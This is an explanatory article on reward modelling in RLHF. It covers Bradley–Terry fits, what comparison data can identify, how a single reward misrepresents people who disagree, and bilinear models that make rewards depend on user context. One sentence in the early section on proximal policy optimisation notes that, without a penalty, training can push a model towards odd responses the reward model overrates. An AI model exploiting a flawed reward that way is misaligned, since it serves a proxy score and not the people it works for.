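# Personalised reward models for RLHF: modelling different people's preferences through user-context interactions

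## How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and developers train the language model to write responses that score well. The method suits qualities such as tone, clarity or tact, where choosing between two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one.

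Most later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF has since become one stage of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside a newer kind of training in which a program checks whether the answer to a problem is right. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the two complementary, since a program can check a sum or a piece of code but cannot judge helpfulness or style. Developers of the largest models still collect human choices. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, paid crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", though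 this does not establish what kind of model Anthropic fits to the choices.

### From a prompt to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model already trained to follow instructions by imitating written demonstrations. Given a prompt, the model produces two responses, and a person picks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president was, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's answer. Nobody can tell from that one choice whether the right name, the caution or the extra length decided it. Separating those explanations takes many comparisons in which the three features don't always occur together.

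*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, so a raw count can overstate how much information a dataset contains. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors often had to guess what a stranger had wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

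Developers then put the fitted reward model to work, usually by further training. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model in small steps, and the quantity it maximises is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed, and τ sets how strongly that change is penalised. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-N sampling is an alternative that takes less compute and leaves the language model unchanged. The system generates N responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward.

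Symbols differ from paper to paper. Lambert writes x for the prompt, as do Liu and colleagues. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) let the reward depend on the person. They write x for the person, s for the prompt and a for the response. The symbols below are theirs, except that the reward is a capital R, because they use a small r for both the reward and the rank.

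| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | User context: a vector of d_x numbers describing the user, such as age, education or survey answers |
| s | Prompt |
| a | Response; a₁ and a₀ are the two responses in a comparison |
| φ(s, a) | Response embedding: a vector of d_φ numbers that a language model computes from prompt and response |
| θ | Weights on the entries of the embedding |
| R | Reward |
| n | Number of comparisons |
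| r | Rank: the number of independent directions in which users' weights can vary |

A "user" is anyone whose preferences the reward model represents, and that includes a paid annotator.

### Scoring a response

A language model reads the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. In the final layer, the last token's vector depends on all the text before it, so it can serve as a summary of the whole text. Normally, an output layer converts this vector into a prediction of the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove the output layer and use the vector as the response embedding φ(s, a). The embedding's length depends on the language model. Liu and colleagues list 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

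The simplest way to get a score from the embedding is a weighted sum,

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

which multiplies each entry of φ by its own weight in θ and adds up the results. In practice there is often a constant as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual form as a weighted sum of the last token's vector plus a number b, and b turns out to have no effect on any comparison.

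Theory and practice differ on whether φ stays fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, hold it fixed and estimate only θ, which lets them prove how fast the estimate improves with more data. Fixing φ also makes the fitting problem convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training can adjust φ too, and training the whole network is common practice. When φ is also trained, the formula still describes the last layer, but a proof that assumes fixed features does not directly apply.

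### From scores to choices

The link between scores and choices is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers a₁ to a₀ as

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = exp R(s, a₁) / [exp R(s, a₁) + exp R(s, a₀)] = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp R(s, a₁) gives the second form. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. People may therefore pick the lower-scoring response now and then without contradicting the model.

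Putting the linear reward into this formula gives

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(θᵀd), with d = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The input is the difference between the two embeddings, the outcome is the person's choice, and the coefficients are θ. Economists use the same model for consumer choices and call it a binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Unlike a textbook regression, this model has no intercept. Swapping the two responses has to turn a probability p into 1 − p, a property that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls antisymmetric structure. An intercept would break this property by favouring whichever response came first.

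Fitting means choosing the θ under which the observed choices are most probable. If a₁ denotes the response that the person chose in each of the n comparisons, the log-likelihood to maximise is

ℓ(θ) = log σ(θᵀd₁) + log σ(θᵀd₂) + … + log σ(θᵀdₙ).

### One comparison in numbers

Lee and colleagues use the example of two answers to "What is a star?", one about a luminous sphere of plasma and the other about a giant glowing ball in the sky. Suppose the embedding had only three entries, one for technical detail, one for everyday wording, and one that equals 1 for every response. The numbers are invented, and the entries of a real embedding seldom have such clear meanings.

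| | Technical detail | Everyday wording | Constant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| a₁, the plasma answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 7.0 |
| a₀, the glowing-ball answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Difference d | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The predicted chance that a person prefers the plasma answer is σ(0.8), or 69%. If the person chooses it, the gradient of the log-likelihood is (1 − 0.69)d. A step of size one along that gradient moves the weights to about (2.19, 0.88, 5) and raises the predicted chance to 72%. If the person chooses the glowing-ball answer instead, the gradient is −0.69d, and a step of the same size moves the weights to about (1.59, 1.28, 5) and lowers the chance to 61%.

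The unexpected choice moved the weights more than twice as far. The factor in front of d is one half at a tie and approaches one when the model is confidently wrong, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is not quite right in describing the update as largest for pairs with similar scores. A misclick on an easy pair therefore changes θ a lot, and so does a sincere choice by someone with unusual taste.

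The example also shows how little we can learn from a single comparison. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the information that one comparison carries about θ is p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where p is the predicted probability. This is larger when the responses' embeddings differ more and when the outcome is harder to predict. The information concerns only the direction of d, so a reward with 4,096 weights needs at least 4,096 comparisons, with differences in independent directions, before the data alone can determine every weight.

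### Only differences in reward are learnable

The third weight stayed at 5 whichever answer the person chose. It adds 5 to both rewards, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Changing it to −100 wouldn't change any predicted choice, so its value can't be learned from any number of comparisons. The constant b in the usual reward formula cancels for the same reason.

The rule is general. Take any reward R and add an amount f(s) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Then

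[R(s, a₁) + f(s)] − [R(s, a₀) + f(s)] = R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀),

and the choice probabilities are unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a proof of this for rankings of any length, together with a second result: the two rewards also lead to the same best language model under the penalised objective. That best model gives each response the probability

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(R(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

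where π_ref is the starting model and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding f(s) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(s) by exp(f(s)/τ), so the extra factor cancels. The missing information thus does no harm when the reward's only job is to rank responses to one prompt.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same cancellation. Solving the equation for the reward gives R(s, a) = τ log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + τ log Z(s). Computing Z(s) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, but Z(s) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, though they still rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

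Since the data cannot determine the overall level of the reward, researchers set it by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's team added a constant that gave the contractors' demonstrations an average reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero because their proofs need a single true θ. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, a 7 for an answer about stars and a 4 for an answer about tax do not show that the first answer is better. The data can, however, determine the size of the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Doubling all the weights in the star example would raise the gap to 1.6 and the predicted chance from 69% to 83%, and enough data would distinguish the two percentages.

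### Where the model assumes that everyone agrees

The standard model assumes one reward for all users. The user context x appears in neither the reward R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a) nor the log-likelihood, where every term contains the same θ even though the n comparisons may come from dozens of people. Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that all annotators share the same preference mechanism, and Lee and colleagues trace it to the reward being a function of the prompt and response alone.

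The Bradley–Terry formula lets any person pick the lower-scoring response by chance, but that chance is the same for everybody, so the randomness does not relax the assumption. In the worked example, an astronomer and a five-year-old each have a 69% probability of preferring the plasma answer. If the child picks the glowing ball every time, under the model that can only be chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that direct preference optimization has the same limitation, because removing the explicit reward model does not settle whose preferences count.

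Adding the user's features to the score, so that R(x, s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a) + wᵀx for any weights w, has no effect on predicted choices. The same person judges both responses, so wᵀx enters both rewards and cancels. Comparison data therefore can't distinguish a generous rater from a severe one if they put the responses in the same order. For a user's age to affect a predicted choice, it has to change how much some feature of the response counts. The interaction matrix Θ contains terms of this kind, which multiply a user feature by a response feature.

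## What one reward function gets wrong when people disagree

Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 2, and the other 30% prefer B by the same gap. A gap of 2 gives each person an 88% chance of choosing their favourite, so over the whole population A wins

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

of the comparisons, or about 65%. A single reward allows only one gap for this pair. The gap that fits best is log(0.652/0.348), about 0.63, and it describes nobody. The majority choose A 88% of the time and the minority 12% of the time, while the model predicts 65% for both. More comparisons would only pin down the 0.63 more precisely.

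A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone A. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy still writes B sometimes, but this doesn't help the minority much. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, training with τ = 1 leads to A 65% of the time, and training with τ = 0.1 leads to A 99.8% of the time. With τ = 1, the B answers go to users at random, so only 56% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if the model always wrote A. To do better than 70%, the system needs information about who is asking.

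### Strength of feeling gets lost

In that example, the single reward and the average reward both favour A, the average by 0.8. The two can also disagree. If 60% of users prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, the average reward favours B by 2.2, but the single reward still favours A.

| | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 3 | 95% |
| Minority (40%) | −10 | under 0.01% |
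| Population average | −2.2 | 57% |
| Single fitted reward | 0.29 | 57% |

The fitted reward is higher for A, although B has a much higher average reward. The logistic curve is almost flat at −10, so the strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the fit. If the minority preferred B by only 5, A would win 57.4% of the comparisons instead of 57.2%.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an extreme case of the same problem. If 70% of people prefer one option by a reward gap of 1, their choices alone give it 51% of the wins, so it comes out ahead however much the other 30% dislike it. The paper also shows that if the reward is linear and the embedding differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted θ is proportional to a weighted average of the users' own reward parameters. Each user's weight is proportional to their average p(1 − p), where p is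 their chance of picking the first response. The weight is therefore largest for users who choose almost at random and falls towards zero as their choices become more predictable.

Their remedy replaces the log-likelihood with the number of comparisons the reward puts in the right order. It recovers the ranking by average reward if users' deviations from the average are symmetric. In simulations with "digital twins", artificial users calibrated to real people, the remedy cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry assumption fails in the 60/40 example, where the new estimator would also choose A because A wins more than half the time.

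### What the fitted reward ranks

Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, a case that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that here scores each response by its average chance of beating another response from the set.

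The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward that can take any value for each response. Leaving aside a small penalty that they add to keep the rewards finite, we can see the reason from the condition for the best fit. For every response a,

sum over b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of σ(R(a) − R(b)).

The left side is the response's total win rate in the data. The right side rises with R(a), so a response with a higher win rate must receive a higher reward.

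Borda count agrees with average reward when the hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response, under a mild condition on the noise. Differences in taste are seldom independent across responses, since a person who likes one technical answer will probably like the next one too. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes material that matters a great deal to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not present average reward as always safer, because it can let whoever has the most extreme preferences determine the result.

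A stranger property is that the ranking depends on which responses people happen to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct a case with two equally common types of user:

| Response | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average, and it beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third 52% of the time. The second response ranks highest when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but the first ranks highest when the third makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though people's preferences stay the same, and unlimited data wouldn't prevent this.

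*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the average mismatch between observed and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The weights matter only when no reward function matches all the probabilities, in which case they determine which errors the fitted model makes.

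Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with people's actual opinions. They estimated rewards for different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer for 136.

Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people strongly want. In another of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, but the standard fit ranks medium first.

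### How much a group must lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on the damage. They divide the population into groups and write η for one group's share of the feedback. The distance between the weights that suit this group and the weights of the single reward is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where D is the maximum length of a response embedding. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is. To compute it, choose another group as a reference point, take the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities, and subtract the largest distance from the reference point to any remaining group. With only two groups, ε is just the distance between them. In a 70/30 split, the factor 1 − η is 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority, so both groups lose something.

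Their main theorem extends the limit to the trained language model. It compares the penalised reward a group gets from the shared model with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The shortfall is at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/τ². They call this an impossibility result, which is a strong term because the bound shrinks towards zero as the groups become more alike. The bound also requires ε to be positive, which can fail for a group whose tastes lie between those of others. The theorem also assumes that one set of weights reproduces the pooled choice probabilities exactly. This is rarely true for more than two responses, because Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models generally isn't a Bradley–Terry model.

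An experiment with film reviews illustrates the theorem. In the preference data, most people wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the language model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely, even though a short positive review would have pleased both groups.

### Majorities that form a cycle

A less demanding aim is to get every majority right: whenever more than half of people prefer one response to another, the first should have the higher reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring exact ties, some reward achieves this if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. The standard example has three equal groups:

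| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a single reward function would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair. Each person's ranking is consistent, so three reward functions, one for each ranking, would describe everyone.

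How common cycles are depends on what one assumes about people's preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues find that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random and that no response is more than a fixed factor more attractive than another. A large enough set then contains many responses that are almost equally attractive, and a single cycle anywhere in the set counts. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether the few best answers to a prompt form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats all three.

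The 60/40 example has no cycle, and the fitted reward matches the majority preference, but the answer it ranks first has the lower average reward.

### Why anonymous choices do not reveal the groups

An obvious response to all this is to work out from the data which types of user exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, have a very short proof that this can't work in general if each anonymous person makes one choice between two responses. Let half the population have weights θ and the other half −θ. For any pair with embedding difference d, the share choosing the first response is

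½σ(θᵀd) + ½σ(−θᵀd) = ½.

Every pair splits evenly, whatever θ is, so two strongly opposed camps produce the same data as a population with no preferences. Related theorems by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons can't recover even the ranking by average reward without further assumptions about the population.

Asking people to choose among three responses instead of two can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons don't show. Suppose half of the users give three responses rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. If people choose with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), only 12% pick the middle response, compared with 33% in a population with no preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution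 of linear rewards. The theorem assumes unlimited users, varied responses, tastes that are independent of the responses shown, and a distribution without extremely heavy tails.

The practical gain is smaller so far. In a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, the method predicted the opposites' choices 52% and 55% of the time from two-way data and 58% from three-way data. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76% and 77%.

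Another remedy is to record which choices came from the same person. Determining all of one user's weights this way would take thousands of varied comparisons from that user. For a partial correction, Shirali and colleagues need only two linked choices per person, which let them estimate how much the reward gap varies between users and adjust the fit for it.

### Telling disagreement from noise

When people split evenly between two answers, they may all be unsure, half may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may care and the interface may have forced them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same person the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and offering a "no preference" button shows how many people don't prefer either answer.

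In the 70/30 example, two different people disagree 45% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 21% of the time. If everyone shared the fitted gap of 0.63, both figures would be 45%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates equals half the variance in expected answers across people, with answers coded as +1 and −1.

The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their taste is known. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do, so asking the questions some time apart would be sensible. The paper's experiments are simulations built from its own proofs, and they do not show how much of the disagreement in real preference data is lasting.

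A popular way to handle noisy annotators is to give each one a reliability parameter β, so that annotator i prefers a₁ with probability

σ(βᵢ[R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)]).

At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and at large β they nearly always pick the response with the higher reward. This models carelessness well, but it can make things worse when annotators have different tastes. If β is set to 1 for the majority in the 70/30 example and can't be negative for anyone, the best fit for every member of the minority is β = 0, and the shared gap rises from 0.63 to 2. The model then describes the majority perfectly but treats the other 30% as if they were choosing carelessly.

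Allowing negative values of β doesn't solve the problem. Setting β = −1 fits the minority's preference for B but reverses their ranking of every other pair, including a correct answer against a garbled one. Under a linear reward, annotator i has the weights βᵢθ, so everyone's weights lie on a single line (as a matrix, they have rank one). That line can't represent both of two people who value accuracy but disagree about length.

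Doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward gap, so a careful person with mild preferences can look identical to a careless person with strong ones. In the lost-intensity example, the minority's gap of 10 is measured relative to the randomness in their own choices. Concluding that they care more than the majority requires assuming that both groups choose with the same amount of randomness, which comparisons alone can't confirm.

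Other methods attach the scale to the prompt instead of the annotator. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that such a scale may reflect more than annotation noise, since people may also disagree because the task is vague or their preferences legitimately differ.

### When the raters are not the audience

In the examples so far, the people giving feedback have also been the model's users. Suppose instead that college students supply 95% of the comparisons and small children 5%, but 90% of the eventual users are children. The students prefer the plasma answer to "What is a star?" by a reward difference of 2, and the children prefer the glowing ball answer by the same amount. The plasma answer wins 84% of the comparisons in the data but would win about 20% among the eventual users. Hiring more students would make the estimate more precise, but it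 would still be wrong for those users.

If the records show who made each comparison, developers can reweight them. Each child's choice needs a weight of 18 and each student's about 0.1. This corrects the proportions, but the 10,000 comparisons are then only as informative as roughly 620 from the right audience, because nearly all the useful information comes from the 500 that children made. If no children took part, no weights will help. Developers must then extrapolate the reward for children, for instance from how preferences change with age among the students. They can't check from the data whether the trend continues down to age five, and choosing responses safely under that uncertainty is a separate problem.

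### Choosing what a single reward should mean

A single reward is often a reasonable choice. Where people agree, pooling their comparisons gives a better estimate than splitting them up. Shirali and colleagues also point to cases when the system does not know who is asking, or when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A public notice, too, needs one wording for all its readers, even if they would have chosen different ones.

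When people disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average reward. Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) give a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary constants. Chakraborty and colleagues aim to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, which gives a ranking that does depend on them.

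In the 60/40 example, suppose each group's reward for its less-liked answer is 0. A and B then tie, because each gives the worst-off group a reward of 0. Adding 5 to both of the minority's rewards makes A win, and adding 5 to both of the majority's makes B win, though neither change affects any predicted choice.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far a policy's reward falls below that of the group's own best policy. Because regret is a difference between two rewards, the constants cancel. In the example, A gives the minority a regret of 10 and B gives the majority a regret of 3, so B is the better fixed choice. Writing A 23% of the time and B otherwise is better still, with an average regret of 2.3 for both groups. In a test with simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, their method had a worst-group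 regret of 1.73, against 3.18 for a single model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward function. It trains a model to predict which response in a pair people would choose, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For the three-way cycle above, this policy writes A, B and C equally often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how far average utility can fall below the best achievable level. If the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies utilities by k, Nash learning can be worse than the best policy by a factor of about k/2. For RLHF, the factor is at least about k. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it can be exponential in k or unlimited, depending on how developers sample the pairs. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

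| Target | Choice in the 60/40 example | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, from the standard fit | A | Anonymous comparisons, and a good reason for the mix of responses compared |
| Majority winner, from Nash learning | A | A model of choices between pairs, and training against an opposing policy |
| Average reward | B | Linked choices or known groups, and a common scale for rewards |
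| Smallest worst-group regret | B, or a mixture with 23% A | Known or inferred groups, the best policy for each, and a common scale |
| Each user's own reward | A for the majority, B for the minority | Information about the user, both in training and when the model answers |

No statistical result can determine which of these targets to use. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

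Their tests also suggest that an ordinary reward model can come fairly close to the average reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on conversations relabelled by three simulated user types, who wanted long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, but required sampling the types' choices repeatedly until they agreed. For real data, they suggest learning a separate reward for each type and relabelling the comparisons with the average. This uses all the data, but it requires training and storing a reward model for every type, even when the final product is one policy for everyone.

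## How a bilinear model lets the user change the reward

A bilinear model computes the reward from a description of the user. Lee and colleagues fit one table of weights to everybody's comparisons, and the table converts a user context x into that person's own weights on the features of a response. If each type of user had a separate reward instead, the model would have to learn it from that type's comparisons alone, and a new type would start with no comparisons to learn from.

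### Why user features must multiply response features

An added term αᵀx, with one weight in α for each user feature, cancels from every comparison because it is the same for both responses. A neural network that takes only x as input also cancels, as does a term g(x, s) that depends on the user and the prompt, such as a bonus for chemists who ask about chemistry. The context can change a predicted choice only through terms that involve both x and the response. The simplest such term is the product of a user feature and a response feature.

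McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that a personal characteristic affects a predicted two-way choice only through the difference between its weights for the two alternatives. Income, for example, can help predict whether someone takes the bus or drives if it has different weights for the bus and the car. Giving each alternative its own weight suits a short, fixed list, but a language model keeps producing new responses, so the weights have to belong to features that many responses share.

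Comparisons between responses don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but that level can still matter when one policy serves several groups. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider choosing the policy with the highest Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the groups' expected rewards. This requires positive rewards, so they add a constant C₀ to all of them. Suppose response A gives two groups rewards of 3 and 0, while response B gives both groups 1. With C₀ = 0.5, the product of the two groups' rewards is 1.75 for A and 2.25 for B, so B wins. With C₀ = 5, the products are 40 and 36, so A wins. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees hold for any C₀ fixed in advance.

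### The interaction matrix

The reward that Lee and colleagues use contains every product of a user feature and a response feature:

R(x, s, a) = xᵀΘφ(s, a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Θᵢⱼ φⱼ(s, a).

The interaction matrix Θ has one row for each user feature and one column for each response feature. The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in the user features x for a fixed response and linear in the response features φ for a fixed user. The entry Θᵢⱼ is how much a user's weight on response feature j increases when user feature i increases by one. If i is years of education and j is technical detail, an entry of 0.1 means that each extra year of education adds 0.1 to the weight on technical detail.

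Grouping the terms as (Θᵀx)ᵀφ(s, a) shows that the model replaces the standard model's shared weights θ with a user weight vector Θᵀx. The rest is unchanged, so the chance that this user prefers a₁ is σ(xᵀΘd), where d is again the difference between the two embeddings.

Take the question "What is a star?" again, this time with an embedding that measures only detail and simplicity. Let the plasma answer have φ = (1, 0) and the glowing-ball answer φ = (0, 1). The first entry of x is 1 for everybody, and the second is 1 for a scientist and 0 for a child. Suppose the interaction matrix is

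| | Detail | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Scientist | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The child's context (1, 0) picks out the top row. The scientist's context (1, 1) adds the two rows together.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on simplicity | Reward gap, plasma minus glowing ball | Chance of choosing plasma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Child | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

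The entry 2.0 means being a scientist adds 2 to the weight on detail. The child also likes detail a little, but likes simplicity more. A single reward fitted to equal numbers of scientists and children would predict 67% for both groups.

The same calculation can be written as a logistic regression whose inputs are the products xᵢdⱼ. For the scientist, the four inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiplying them by the entries of Θ, which are 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and −1.5, and adding the results gives the gap of 3. Standard software can therefore fit Θ, and the fitting problem is convex as long as φ is fixed and Θ is unconstrained. The drawback is that the model needs one coefficient for every pair of features.

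With a real embedding, the columns have no labels like "detail". A developer can learn what a row of Θ does by using it to score some responses and looking at which ones score highest.

### The shared baseline

The row for the constant 1 is a baseline that all users share, and the other rows describe departures from it. The baseline is the weight vector of a user whose other features are all zero, so its meaning depends on how we code those features. In the star example, it describes the child. Coding scientists as ½ and children as −½ would make the baseline (1.5, 0.25), halfway between the two, without changing any prediction. If x contained age in years, the baseline would describe a newborn, so it helps to subtract the average age first.

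Without the constant, the child's context would be zero, and the model would predict an even split on every pair. Two users with opposite contexts, x and −x, would have opposite preferences about everything. The simulations by Lee and colleagues include no constant and draw each entry of x uniformly between −1 and 1. The average weight vector is then zero, so the simulated population has no taste in common. All the methods they compare use the bilinear reward, so the omission doesn't favour one over another, but it means the simulations can't show how much a personal reward improves on a good shared one.

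A constant in φ, on the other hand, is useless, because its column of Θ would hold the weights α of the additive term, which cancel. Any entry of φ that depends only on the prompt also cancels. In the same simulations, 20 of the 29 entries of φ are of this kind, so no number of comparisons could determine their columns of Θ. This violates the paper's assumption that the data can determine every entry of Θ, but it does no practical harm, because those columns never affect which response scores highest.

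### Familiar models inside the bilinear form

Lee and colleagues point out that several earlier reward models are special cases of theirs. If the context consists only of the constant, Θ has a single row and the reward reduces to the standard model, θᵀφ(s, a).

The reliability parameter β fits as well, if it is a linear function of the context. Write β(x) = xᵀb, where b holds one weight for each user feature. Then

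R(x, s, a) = β(x)θᵀφ(s, a) = xᵀ(bθᵀ)φ(s, a),

so Θ = bθᵀ. Each row is a multiple of the same θ, which makes it a matrix of rank one. The rows (0.5, 1.0) and (2.0, −1.5) are not multiples of each other, so no reliability parameter could reproduce the scientist and the child.

Liu and colleagues also note that the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others. The bilinear form can represent this only if φ contains every response feature multiplied by an indicator for the kind of prompt.

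If users instead fall into M known types, x can have a 1 in the position of the user's type and 0 everywhere else. For a user of type m, Θᵀx is then row m of Θ, so each type has its own reward. Zhong and colleagues use this model and call the types "parties". A party can be one person or a whole stakeholder group, as long as the data record which party each comparison came from. In the star example, the rows would be (2.5, −0.5) for scientists and (0.5, 1.0) for children, and the predictions would be the same as before.

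They want a single policy for all parties, and one of their examples shows why the labels help even then. Half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly, as they do for any two exactly opposed groups. Modelling a reward for each party shows that B gives everyone ½, while A and C each give half the people 0. Maximising Nash welfare therefore picks B.

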